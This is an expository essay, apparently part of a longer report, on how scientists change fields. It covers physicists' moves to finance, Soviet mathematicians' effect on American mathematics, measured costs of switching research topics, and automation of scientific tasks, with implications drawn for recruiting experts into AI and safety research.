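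Many physicists stayed in the field while they waited for permanent jobs. Postdoctoral posts, once a short step towards such a job, became a place to wait for one, and by 2004 two-thirds of new physics PhDs expected to take a postdoc. Some physicists used the lull to change topic. According to Physics Today, Kaiser has argued that the crash brought physicists back to curiosity-driven questions in quantum theory, and that this work eventually led to advances in quantum information science.

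### Wall Street and the Super Collider

Physicists began to move to Wall Street in the late 1970s, after growth in science spending had slowed and graduates of the 1960s had filled the teaching posts, according to CorpWatch's *They Tried to Outsmart Wall Street*. Banks needed people who could express a contract as equations and calculate its price. The best-known such contract was the option, which gives its owner the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. The standard formula for an option's value comes from a differential equation that most physicists, unlike most bankers, could solve.

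Finance did not take very many physicists, although it became famous as a destination for them. Nobody counted those who moved. In *Physicists in Finance* (1997), Joseph Pimbley, who had made the move himself, guessed from personal experience alone that between 100 and 1,000 people with physics doctorates worked in finance. Twelve years later, an anonymous analyst quoted by CorpWatch also guessed 1,000. About 24,000 people earned physics doctorates in the United States between 1945 and 1975 alone, so even the highest guess would equal only 4% of that group.

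Pimbley's account explains why the move was attractive. A newcomer could be useful within six months and ready for more responsibility within a year. Someone who started at $60,000 would usually earn over $100,000 within two years, roughly the most a physicist could expect at the end of a career. But Pimbley missed the feeling of adding to a body of knowledge that would outlive him. Most of those who left had come straight from graduate school or a postdoctoral post, and few had given up an established research career.

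Physics had a second boom in the 1980s, when military spending rose again and the National Science Foundation forecast a national shortage of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010. The number of physics doctorates climbed nearly to its old peak. When the Cold War ended, the jobs again failed to appear, and Kirby and Czujko warned in *The Physics Job Market* in December 1993 that universities were training far more physicists than there were jobs for.

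Two months earlier, Congress had cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas. Its expected cost had reached at least $11 billion, according to Physics Today (1994). Kevles argues in *Good-bye to the SSC* that American physicists had owed much of their influence to national security and lost that protection when the Soviet Union collapsed. Giudice (2011) gives more weight in *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* to Congress's determination to reduce the budget deficit.

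The cancellation is the closest thing in this period to a natural experiment, because it ended the jobs of a known group of specialists all at once. The laboratory had employed 190 physicists with doctorates. A year later, *Science* magazine estimated that about half had found work outside physics. The last of the physicists left the laboratory in June 1995.

Physics Today followed several of them. Fred Gilman, the laboratory's deputy director, became a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Jim Dunlea, who had finished his doctorate in 1987 and worked on one of the collider's detectors, joined a consulting firm and worked at Fidelity Investments. He had found it hard to make employers understand what he could do, and the president of the firm that hired him happened to be a former physicist. George Yost, a former leader of the same detector project, taught himself a programming language and looked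 for contract work.

The evidence that the cancellation sent physicists to Wall Street is mostly anecdotal. In *Physics versus finance*, Blyth remembers two Harvard roommates who were close to finishing doctorates in theoretical physics and quickly found jobs at Goldman Sachs. The Harvard Crimson's *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives* reported that many other recent graduates had gone to financial firms, but gave no total.

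In these five decades, most physicists took jobs that paid them to use their skills, at universities, weapons laboratories or banks. Concern about nuclear weapons changed the careers of a few and took up the spare time of a few thousand more. More might have changed careers if they could, but in 1946 a physicist who wanted to work full-time on limiting nuclear weapons had almost nowhere to apply, and even Rotblat needed a medical school's salary. An AI researcher with similar worries can now find a paid job in safety research, so if the funding lasts, concern could change the careers of a larger share of scientists than it did after 1945.

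## 1990 to 2015: theories of where talent goes, and the Soviet mathematicians

While physicists were moving to Wall Street, three American economists worried about how such moves affected the country. Productivity was growing slowly, and many of the most able young Americans were becoming lawyers and security traders. In *The Allocation of Talent*, Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991) modeled how able people choose an occupation and how their choices affect economic growth.

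The model is about people with general gifts, such as intelligence and energy. Unlike a great singer, who has little reason to do anything except sing, a clever and energetic graduate could become an entrepreneur, a lawyer or a government official. In the model, she chooses the occupation where being slightly better than her rivals earns her the most extra money.

Where talented people go depends partly on the size of the market. A gifted athlete would rather be the tenth-best tennis player in the world than the best volleyball player, because far more people pay to watch tennis. It also depends on how quickly returns fall as the work expands. A surgeon can operate for at most 16 hours a day, whereas an inventor can put her idea into a product and sell it to millions. It depends, too, on how much of the gain people keep. Patents help inventors keep more, while teams that don't give individual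 credit put off the people who expect to contribute most.

### A worked example

Suppose a person of ability *A* can run either a laboratory or a company. With *H* staff, she produces *A* × *Hᵃ*, where *a* is between 0 and 1. The closer *a* is to 1, the more slowly returns fall as she adds staff. She hires until one more worker would cost more than he brings in. A more able person gets more from the same number of staff, so she hires more people, and her earnings rise in proportion to *A* raised to the power 1/(1 − *a*).

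If *a* is 1/2 in the laboratory and 2/3 in the company, doubling her ability multiplies her earnings by four in the laboratory and by eight in the company. The table shows invented earnings in thousands of dollars a year, where the laboratory pays 90 × *A*² and the company pays 60 × *A*³.

| Ability | Laboratory | Company | Company, if she keeps only 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 60 | 36 |
| 1.5 | 203 | 203 | 122 |
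| 2 | 360 | 480 | 288 |
| 2.5 | 563 | 938 | 563 |

People with ability below 1.5 choose the laboratory, and everyone above that chooses the company. If investors or colleagues take 40% of the company's gains, the dividing line rises to 2.5. A bigger market lowers it. If demand pushes up the price of the company's product by 20% and wages stay the same, its leader earns 73% more, and even someone of ability 1 does better at the company than in the laboratory.

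In this model, the most talented people crowd into the same activity, perhaps too many of them. Murphy and colleagues assume that the best entrepreneur in each industry sets its rate of progress, because everyone else copies her methods. The second-best person would do more good by leading another industry, but she earns more by joining the best entrepreneur's industry. The economists accept that talented people may also learn from working near each other, but they see no reason why the number who gather for the money would match the number who benefit from being together.

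Crowding can also be self-reinforcing. When an industry makes a technical advance, it can pay more for talent, and the talent it attracts produces further advances. The economists thought this might explain the rapid innovation in American finance in the 1980s. They also expected talent to prefer young industries, where able people can start firms and keep the gains. Both points fit AI, though the economists did not design their model to explain it.

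### Useful and harmful work

Highly paid work isn't always useful. Economists use "rent seeking" to mean trying to gain wealth by taking it from others rather than by producing more, as when an official collects bribes. If rent seeking pays able people best, some who would have improved technology as entrepreneurs choose it instead, and growth slows.

Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, made a similar argument with examples from ancient Rome, early China and medieval and Renaissance Europe. He defined entrepreneurs broadly, as people who find ingenious ways to add to their wealth, power or prestige. Their work can be productive, unproductive or destructive, depending largely on what their society rewards. In imperial China, the most able people usually sought government posts, which let them take bribes and spend tax revenue on their families. Baumol concluded that governments can change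 what enterprising people do more easily than they can change how many there are.

To test their version, Murphy and colleagues compared 91 countries, using the share of college students in engineering as a rough measure of productive talent and the share in law as a measure of rent seeking. Income per person grew about 0.5 percentage points a year faster between 1970 and 1985 in countries where engineering's share was 10 percentage points higher. It grew about 0.3 points a year slower where law's share was 10 points higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

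This is weak support for the theory. Once the economists accounted for investment, schooling, government spending and political instability, the benefit of engineers disappeared in the full sample, though some of it remained among the 55 countries with at least 10,000 students. Countries with many engineers also tended to invest more, so it is hard to tell which caused the growth. The theory is also about ability, which enrolment figures don't measure.

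The idea that pay and social value can diverge doesn't depend on these regressions. An AI company can sell a more capable system, but much of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people who never pay for it. If nobody makes up the difference, salaries will draw too few able people into safety research.

### What scientists give up for freedom

The model leaves out people's enjoyment of their work, and scientists often say they value freedom more than money. This is hard to test because companies that let their scientists publish may also hire better scientists and pay them more. A simple comparison of salaries could then make freedom seem to come with extra pay.

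Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, collected the job offers that postdoctoral biologists received before they accepted one. Many had several, so he could compare what different employers offered the same person. In the working-paper version, companies that let employees publish offered 25% less on average. The discount remained when he left out academic jobs. But it appeared only when he compared offers to the same person, which suggests that differences in ability hide it in ordinary salary data.

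Enjoyment may not explain all of the 25% discount. A young biologist who publishes builds a reputation that may earn her a better job later, so some of the discount could be an investment. The company may benefit too, since publishing gives it earlier access to other scientists' discoveries. If it shares that benefit with its staff through higher pay, they value freedom at more than 25%.

Suppose the company in the worked example forbids publication, and everyone therefore values its pay a quarter less. The dividing line rises from 1.5 to 2, so some able people stay in the laboratory for the freedom to publish. People above that line still choose the company, because its financial advantage grows with ability while the discount stays at a quarter. Elite researchers might care more about freedom than other scientists, but Stern's sample can't show whether they do, because it consists of biologists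 near the start of their careers. If elite researchers don't care more, an AI company offering several times a professor's salary could easily attract them even if it forbade publication.

### Soviet specialists reach American mathematics

Theories of where talent goes are hard to test because people usually choose their fields with the rewards in mind. The collapse of the Soviet Union suddenly changed the rewards for American mathematicians after they had chosen their field.

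From the 1930s, Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Soviet journals, and the authorities opened their letters to and from abroad. Soviet and American mathematics developed differently. In the late 1980s, differential equations made up almost 18% of Soviet papers but only about 5% of American ones, and Soviet mathematicians wrote very little about statistics.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States, which had about 29,000 active mathematicians. From 1992 to 2008 these 336 émigrés published an average of 27 papers each, compared with 7 for the Americans. Their share of papers by established mathematicians in the United States rose from almost nothing to about 12% in the ten fields where Soviet mathematics had been relatively strongest, but stayed below 4% in the ten where American mathematics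 had been.

Some Americans were delighted by the arrival of Soviet mathematicians. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck for 20 years on a problem that nobody in the country could help him with, until a Soviet visitor helped him. But the newcomers also needed jobs, and in 1991 unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12%.

To find out which effect was larger, Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, used publication records that cover most of the twentieth century. For each American, they calculated how closely the mix of fields in his or her earlier papers matched the Soviet mix. They then estimated, in simplified form:

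papers per year = *θ* × (overlap × after 1992) + career stage + person effect + year effect

The person and year effects work like the cluster and year effects in Gross and Sampat's patent study, so *θ* measures how much more output changed after 1992 for people whose work overlapped with Soviet research.

It was negative. Someone whose mix of fields matched the Soviet one perfectly lost about 2.2 papers between 1992 and 2008 relative to someone with no overlap, which is a third of the average American's output. Hardly anyone was at either extreme. A more realistic comparison uses the output that the economists expected from each group, given its members' earlier publications and career stage:

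| Group, by overlap with Soviet research | Expected papers a year, 1992–99 | Actual papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter of Americans | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Lowest quarter | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

The Americans whose work overlapped most with the Soviets' published about a fifth fewer papers than expected, and about a fifth fewer among the world's most-cited 10%. The result held when Borjas and Doran accounted for each field's own changes over time, so declining interest in Soviet-style subjects does not explain it.

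American mathematics as a whole didn't clearly grow. The émigrés made up for most of the papers the Americans no longer wrote, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Borjas and Doran think the main reason is that universities created hardly any new posts. Full-time faculty in departments that award doctorates rose only from 6,008 to 6,147 in the four years from 1990–91. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all of them refused.

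Young mathematicians suffered most. Among those with less than ten years' experience, someone with complete overlap was about three times as likely to stop publishing in a given year as someone with none. The gap was much smaller among more experienced mathematicians. The records don't show whether the people who stopped had taken other jobs, such as on Wall Street, or were still doing mathematics but couldn't get it published.

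Others moved to a different university. Complete overlap raised the chance of moving by 17 percentage points. Younger mathematicians were also about 10 points more likely to leave if their university hired a Soviet émigré, while older ones were no more likely to. Those who left universities that hired émigrés went to institutions with about 91% lower output, by the economists' estimate. But the émigrés often went to leading departments, and nearly every move from a leading department is to a less productive one, so the newcomers can't have caused all of that drop.

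Working with a Soviet émigré seems to have protected people. Among Americans with high overlap, those who wrote a paper with an émigré produced as many highly cited papers as before, but not more. However, the émigrés may simply have chosen the strongest partners.

### Who changed topic

Mathematicians could also avoid the competition by working on something else. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) followed 78,684 American mathematicians through more than 700,000 papers. They labelled the ten fields with the most Soviet papers "Soviet-style" and the other 63 "American-style", and used each person's first paper as the starting point.

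In the 1980s, mathematicians who had started in a Soviet-style field published 30–35% of their later papers in American-style fields. By 2005 the share was about 50%. Those who had started in American-style fields continued to publish about 20% of their papers in Soviet-style fields. After adjusting for career stage and differences between people, Borjas and Doran estimate the extra movement out of Soviet-style fields at about 12 percentage points.

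Mathematicians outside the United States also left Soviet-style fields at an increased rate, and the American increase was only about 3 points larger. Other countries received émigrés too, and Soviet papers now competed for space in journals everywhere. Allowing for this, the economists estimate that immigration accounts for about 7.5 of the 12 points in America. The estimate is only approximate because it assumes that new Soviet ideas affected every country equally.

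The best mathematicians were the least likely to leave their field. The increase in moves to a new kind of field fell to zero for people who published about 3.5 papers a year, a rate that only 1% of American mathematicians reached. People with at least ten years' experience, who usually had tenure, were also less likely to move. The best mathematicians lost less time than others when they did switch, so Borjas and Doran think they stayed because they gained most from having brilliant new colleagues nearby, rather than because they had the most to lose by switching.

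Switching fields was slow for most people. Before 1992, mathematicians from Soviet-style fields published their first American-style paper an average of 2.3 years after their previous paper. After 1992, the average gap was 5.1 years. For moves in the opposite direction, it grew from 2.2 to 3.4 years. These gaps are an early sign of the switching costs that economists later measured more directly, but learning a new field may not explain the whole delay. Some people may have switched because their old work had stopped producing papers.

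New mathematicians could avoid these difficulties by choosing a different field from the start. About 33% of them published their first paper in a Soviet-style field in 1989, compared with 22% in 2007. The decline was 5.5 percentage points larger in the United States than in the rest of the world. A field under pressure can therefore shrink for many years even if its established experts never leave.

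### How far the influx resembles automation

For an American who worked on differential equations, the Soviet influx had much in common with automation. Many competing results appeared suddenly, for reasons unrelated to his own work. The influx affected some fields much more than others. The number of jobs and the attention available from leading mathematicians barely changed, and his theorems, though still correct, did less for his career.

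Borjas and Doran compared 26 countries and found larger losses where more émigrés had arrived, but also where mathematicians competed more in international journals. Rivals therefore didn't have to work in the same department to cause losses. AI-generated theorems could also cause losses through competition in journals, without taking anybody's post.

But most of the émigrés also competed for salaries, and a university that hired one often had one less post for a young American. An AI system doesn't take up a professorship, so universities that keep funding mathematics could avoid that part of the damage. If they instead cut posts because they think AI has made mathematicians less necessary, the damage would be worse.

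The Soviet influx was also limited to a few hundred people, most of them experts in particular subjects, so Americans could move to subjects the newcomers knew little about. AI keeps improving and works across many fields, so a mathematician who spends five years retraining might find that AI can already do the work in the new field. That makes leaving mathematics entirely more attractive than it was in 1992.

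Every mathematician can use an AI system, but only 2.8% of the Americans whose papers Borjas and Doran could trace ever published with a Soviet émigré. If AI mainly complements a mathematician's judgement, many more people could have the protection that those few co-authors seem to have had. If it comes to replace that judgement, elite mathematicians lose the advantage that kept them in their fields in the 1990s, and the fact that they stayed then is a poor guide to what they will do now.

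### Fields medallists after the prize

Fields medallists have little left to lose or prove, so they can choose their work more freely than most. What they do after winning is therefore better evidence of what elite mathematicians want to work on. Borjas and Doran (2013), in *Prizes and Productivity*, compared medallists with similarly brilliant contenders who did not win the prize.

The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award, after which the medallists fell behind. They became much more likely to try unfamiliar topics, sometimes outside pure mathematics. Papers in a new field take longer to prepare, which accounts for about half of the decline. The rest could have many causes, including a winner's other duties or less need to publish.

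The most successful mathematicians mostly stayed in their fields when strong competitors arrived, but explored more when a prize made them secure. This comparison covers very few people, since the Fields Medal goes to at most four every four years, but it suggests that elite researchers may be more likely to change topic because of security than because of competition. Tsimerman had the security of the medal and faced strong new competition from AI when he announced his move to OpenAI.

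Medallists' falling output may not be a loss to science. In a paper count, a routine theorem counts as much as a paper that starts a new field, and useful work that never reaches a mathematics journal is left out. If Tsimerman finds a way to prove that AI agents will behave safely but publishes fewer theorems, a study like this one would count his move as a fall in productivity.

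## 2020 to 2025: measuring what it costs a scientist to change field

American mathematicians who left Soviet-style fields took years to publish in new ones, but nobody can tell how much of that time they spent learning. Economists have since measured more directly how hard it is to change field, by estimating how much money it takes to persuade a scientist to take up a different topic and by comparing scientists' papers on topics close to their earlier work with their papers on more distant ones.

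### The price of a small move

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used medical researchers' choices between two kinds of US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funding to estimate how much money would make up for working on a less familiar topic. In NIH's open competitions, scientists propose their own topics. NIH also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for a subject its staff have picked, such as new technology for studying the microbes that live in the human body. A scientist who answers a request gives up some freedom of topic in return for a chance at that money.

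Myers, an economist at Harvard, compared the requests with the earlier papers of about 140,000 scientists who could have answered them. An algorithm scored how similar each request was to a scientist's past work by looking for shared terms, and gave rare terms more weight. Two documents that both discuss the same obscure virus score higher than two that both discuss cells. In simplified form, he then estimated:

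chance of applying = effect of similarity + effect of money + effect of expected rivals + other features of the request

The equation needs to include rivals because a large amount of funding attracts competitors, which makes it less attractive to each of them. Leaving rivals out would make scientists look less interested in money than they are. In one version of the model, the estimated effect of money rose by about 70% when Myers included them.

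Similarity still mattered much more than money. In the same version, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, compared with 4.1 in 10,000 for a one-standard-deviation increase in money. Most of the response came from scientists already working on almost the same thing. Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

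Myers used these responses to calculate how much more funding scientists would need to take on less familiar work. To accept a project one standard deviation less similar to her past work, a scientist would need about four times as much expected funding, meaning the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. One standard deviation is a small move. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is about the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. The abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the amount at an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract gives no dollar figure.

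The fourfold estimate is for research grants, which mostly pay for staff, equipment and supplies, so it doesn't mean that an AI company must quadruple a professor's salary. One piece of equipment in a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000, and a mathematician who changes topic has no such laboratory to replace. NIH staff also told Myers that they used requests to fill gaps where the agency had no active grants. If scientists had been avoiding those subjects for reasons other than the cost of switching, part of the estimate reflects dislike of the topic.

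The estimate also does not extend to long moves, because people do change field. If every further standard deviation multiplied the price by four, a move of three standard deviations would cost 64 times as much, and hardly anyone would make one. The losses from a long move probably follow a different pattern, perhaps a large one-off loss and little more after that.

NIH may still have got good value. In Myers's sample, the scientists who applied to open competitions and those who answered requests had similar records, with about 17 papers each as first or last author. After the funding decision, the open applicants published an average of 9.0 further papers in those positions, and those who answered requests published 10.3. Myers concludes that targeted research may attract scientists productive enough to more than offset its extra cost. A funder that wants more AI safety research might see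 the same benefit, but it would have to offer enough money to interest people whose work is not already close to the subject.

### How the pivot penalty works

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) examines how well scientists' papers do after they change field, whereas Myers measured what scientists demand before they move. It covers 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020, all by researchers with at least five publications. Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far each paper was from its author's recent work by comparing the journals it cited with those cited in the author's papers from the previous three years. The distance is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions and 1 if it cites none of them.

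Suppose a number theorist writes a paper about neural networks, and her references come from three places:

| Source of the cited work | References in her papers of the past three years | References in the new paper |
|---|---|---|
| Number theory journal | 30 | 0 |
| General mathematics journal | 40 | 3 |
| Machine learning conference | 0 | 4 |

Multiplying the two numbers in each row and adding the results gives 30 × 0 + 40 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 120. The length of each column is the square root of the sum of its squares, which is √(30² + 40²) = 50 for the old papers and √(3² + 4²) = 5 for the new one. The similarity is 120 / (50 × 5) = 0.48, so the distance is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52.

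This is a medium-sized move. Hill and colleagues describe three authors who turned to COVID-19 research in 2020, with distances of 0.18, 0.51 and 0.95. If the number theorist had cited only the machine learning conference, her distance would be 1, even if her proof relied entirely on techniques she had used for decades. The distance measures how much the research she cites has changed, which may differ from how much she had to learn.

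The economists found that 7.4% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the top 5% most cited for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. They call this drop the pivot penalty, and they found it in patents too. It has grown over the past five decades, so today's experts may find it harder to change subject than the physicists who took up radar in 1940 did.

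Part of the gap between 7.4% and 2.2% is due to differences between people, because researchers who write less influential papers may also change field more. When Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers only with that person's other papers, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

Even this comparison could mislead, because a scientist may change topic when her old ideas have run out, and her next paper might have done badly even if she had stayed. The economists therefore looked for events that pushed people out of a topic at a time they didn't choose. One such event was the retraction of a paper that other scientists had been building on, and the economists used records of 13,455 retractions. Researchers who moved for this reason also suffered a penalty. This is better evidence that moving itself does harm than the raw gap is, though losing the foundation of one's past work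 could hurt in other ways.

### Objections to the measure

If a database merged the records of two scientists with the same name, it would show a large change of field that never happened. Hill and colleagues looked for this error by hand in the publication lists of ten authors with distances above 0.95. They compared 158 papers with CVs, personal websites and similar sources, and confirmed that the large majority were attributed to the right person, including all ten papers that had produced the extreme scores.

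In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the paper questioned the use of journals instead of fields. The data divides science into 40,225 journals, so two papers on the same subject can look far apart. When the economists repeated the analysis with 154 fields, large moves became rare, with 5% of papers scoring above 0.5, but the penalty remained.

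The reviewer's other concerns are harder to settle with citation data. The rewards of changing field may come late, and they may not show up in citations to the researcher's first paper in the new field. If a mathematician's first AI paper is mediocre but gives two specialists an idea for a much better one, the specialists' paper gets most of the credit.

Reviewers' prejudice against outsiders could also produce a penalty. If editors rejected good papers for crossing fields, those papers would end up in obscure journals, where fewer people would cite them. But *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* reports only modest links between a paper's interdisciplinarity and its treatment by journals and reviewers. Some kinds of interdisciplinary work did better than ordinary papers and some did worse. Scientists can write interdisciplinary papers without changing field, so this doesn't rule out prejudice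 against newcomers, but it makes a general bias a less convincing explanation for such a large penalty.

### Scientists turn to COVID-19

Hill and colleagues counted about 95,500 papers published in 2020 with COVID-19 or the new coronavirus in the title or abstract. Scientists from all parts of science worked on COVID, and many moved unusually far from their earlier work, though not all by choice. Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers for *Why researchers change direction*, and several mentioned malaria researchers whose institutions had redeployed them to COVID.

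During the pandemic, demand for research on the virus was enormous, so papers about it received far more citations than other papers. But among the COVID papers, those whose authors had moved furthest from their previous research were less likely to be highly cited. An economist who wrote about the virus could therefore attract more readers than usual and still contribute less than someone who had studied epidemics for years.

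AI research is also in great demand, so newcomers' citation counts may be a poor guide to how well they have adapted. This may help explain a result that seems to contradict the pivot penalty. *Become a better you* (2021) compared scientists' early papers with their later ones and found that those who had changed direction most were the most likely to have become more highly cited. Some of them may have moved to subjects where papers attract more citations. Others may have done better work after a difficult start, which is easier to detect by comparing early and later work than by comparing single papers. The sample may also overstate movers' success, since someone who changes field, fails and stops publishing has few later papers to compare.

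COVID researchers were also in a hurry, and those who published in 2020 had at most a year to learn about the virus. A mathematician who takes a job in AI can usually spend longer learning before anyone expects results, though perhaps not much longer if Tsimerman's two-year forecast also held for AI research.

### Changing field before a career begins

Established scientists can lose skills, reputation and contacts when they change field. Students have few of these, so they should lose less by switching. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, using all 171,347 applications for doctoral study at a large public research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree.

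An average-sized change of subject reduced the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%, after allowing for grades and other differences. A slightly lower undergraduate grade average had about the same effect. Among students who enrolled, changing subject reduced the rate of graduating at any given time by 10.7%. Those who had changed subject published about as much as their classmates and received similar numbers of citations, but they were no more likely to produce outstanding work. These results don't support the popular idea that outsiders fail more often but occasionally achieve something spectacular, at least in the early years of a career.

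Applicants who changed subject also had lower undergraduate grades, averaging 3.53 out of 4 for the larger moves compared with 3.61 for those who stayed. This matters for the pivot penalty because it suggests that people who move are, on average, slightly weaker candidates before they switch. AI companies that recruit prizewinning mathematicians are instead choosing from the strongest candidates. Borjas and Doran found that the best mathematicians lost less time when they switched. But Hill and colleagues found a penalty at every level of productivity, so great ability probably reduces the penalty without removing it.

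A recommendation from someone in the new field may help. In Xiang and colleagues' main analysis, the admissions penalty for changing field was about three-quarters smaller for applicants who had one, but the difference could be due to chance. It was statistically significant under two other measures of the distance between fields. A recommender can vouch for an applicant and may also have taught her some of the subject, so it is unclear whether contacts or knowledge explains the smaller penalty.

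### What this implies for experts moving into AI

Newcomers to AI were about 30% as likely as specialists to write a highly cited paper (2.2% against 7.4%). This ratio doesn't measure the relative value of their work, because it mixes the effect of changing field with differences between people, and citations aren't the same as progress. A company can benefit greatly from a better training method that it never publishes. In safety research, a careful demonstration that a popular method fails might prevent serious harm but attract fewer citations than the method itself.

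The results do, however, suggest that experts probably lose some of their value when they change field. Xiang and colleagues note evidence from Hill and colleagues that expertise, reputation and professional networks tie people to their old field. A company can replace some of these quickly. A physicist who joins a large AI laboratory gets colleagues, computing power and a problem to work on from her first day, much as the Rad Lab's recruits did. If she tries to enter the field from her university, she has to find all of these herself.

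Some physicists have moved into AI very successfully. Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, helped to show in 2020 that language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, training data and computing power, and he later co-founded Anthropic. The work drew on a physicist's habit of looking for simple laws in messy measurements. But, as with the physicists who moved into biology, we can't judge from well-known successes how much scientists usually lose by changing field.

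The pivot penalty persists across different kinds of collaboration, including work with new co-authors. Working in a team might let an expert contribute without learning the whole field, as Ono does at Axiom, and one of Coburn's interviewees called collaborations the place "where a lot of the magic happens". But any benefit from teamwork has been too small, on average, to cancel the penalty. Hill and colleagues attribute every co-authored paper to each of its authors, so their figures already include people who contributed a familiar technique to someone else's project.

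Patents suggest that companies also differ from universities in how far their researchers move. Inventors tend to make either very small moves or very large ones. Hill and colleagues think this may be because managers assign them to problems. A professor can choose a topic close to what she knows, whereas a company may move an inventor to wherever it needs people. The inventor would then start further from her expertise, but with more help.

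### Whether AI tools make switching cheaper

Language models could make some parts of changing field easier. A mathematician can ask one to explain an unfamiliar paper, write the code for an experiment or translate a problem into terms she knows. Myers's and Hill's data mostly predate these tools, so they may overstate what she would now lose while learning a new field. AI can help less with reputation and networks, since it can't make other researchers trust her.

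So far, AI has not clearly led scientists to explore more. In January 2026 James Evans, of the University of Chicago, and colleagues published a study of 41 million papers in *Nature*. According to FQxI's *Risky Business*, they found that authors who used AI published more than three times as many papers as others, but that the tools favoured established fields over new ideas. AI users may have been more productive anyway. The result also describes research as a whole, so individual scientists could still have moved between established fields more easily than before. Still, a tool trained on existing papers should help most where there are many of them, so it would be more useful to someone entering mainstream machine learning than to someone entering a small or new area of safety research.

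AI also helps the specialists a newcomer competes with. If it doubled everyone's output, she would contribute twice as much to the field, but her papers would be no more likely to reach the top 5%, and citation data would show the same pivot penalty as before. To find out whether AI has made switching fields easier, researchers would need to measure how long newcomers take to do useful work with and without AI.

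Learning a new field faster matters most if human judgement will soon lose its value. Suppose human judgement stays scarce for two more years. A mathematician who needs 18 months to learn the field has six months left to contribute, but if AI cuts her learning time to six months, she has 18. But an AI that can teach her that quickly may already be able to do much of the work she is learning to do.

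## 2018 to 2026: machines take over parts of scientific work

Entering a new field is hard, and an expert has little reason to do it while her skills are still in demand in her old one. After automation, that demand depends on which of her tasks the machine has taken over and on how many more results people want once results are easier to produce. Economists have theories about both, and structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins, has been a test case for them since 2021.

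### When automation makes an expert more valuable

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe how automation has opposing effects on the demand for workers. A machine that takes over a task displaces the people who did it. But it also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more, and producers need more people for the tasks the machine can't do. New technology also creates tasks that didn't exist before, such as checking the machine's output.

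David Autor and Neil Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), add that the effect on pay depends on which tasks disappear. If a machine removes the simple parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do earn more. If it removes the expert parts, more people can do what is left, so employment can grow while pay falls. Autor and Thompson found both patterns in four decades of American data. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the harder problems, so their pay rose as their numbers shrank. Inventory clerks lost the more expert parts of their work, so their pay fell as their numbers grew.

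AI could take over the skill that makes a scientist rare, such as a difficult type of calculation she spent ten years mastering. This can happen even to the best people in a field, as mathematicians found in 2026 when AI began to prove major theorems. Most scientists would expect to be like the accounting clerks instead, because they think of data cleaning and literature searches as the simple part of their work.

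Research also has steps that can ruin a whole project if they go wrong. Michael Kremer modeled this kind of production in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, the quality of the whole is the quality of each step multiplied together. If each of a project's ten steps has a 99% chance of being right, the whole project has a 90% chance. If the chance for one step falls to 50%, the project's chance falls to 46%.

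Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb applied this idea to machines in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). In their model, a worker whose tasks a machine takes over can spend more time on the tasks she keeps. Suppose a project has four steps, and a researcher does a step perfectly if she spends 20 hours on it but only half as well if she spends 10. With 40 hours, she gives each step 10, and the quality of the project is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06. If a machine takes over two steps and does each with a quality of 0.8, she can spend 20 hours on each of the others, and the quality of the project rises to 1 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, about ten times as high.

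If the machine's quality were only 0.2, the result would be 0.04, and she would do better to work alone. An expert may therefore gain a lot from a good machine that does half her job, and be right to refuse a bad one. She stops being valuable only when the machine can do the last steps too.

### How many people automation frees

Suppose 100 people work in a field and AI takes over, at no cost, the tasks that fill 70% of their working time. They could then produce up to 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as many results. If demand for results only doubles, the field needs 100 × 2 × 0.3 = 60 people, and the other 40 are free to go elsewhere. If demand rises fourfold, the field needs 120 people and has to hire 20 more.

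The average of 70% can hide large differences between people. Suppose 20 of the 100 are leaders who spend 20% of their time on routine technical work, and 80 are juniors who spend 82.5%. After automation, 16 leaders and 14 juniors could produce the original output.

| | Leaders | Juniors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before automation | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Staff needed if demand doubles | 32 | 28 | 60 |
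| Staff needed if demand rises fourfold | 64 | 56 | 120 |

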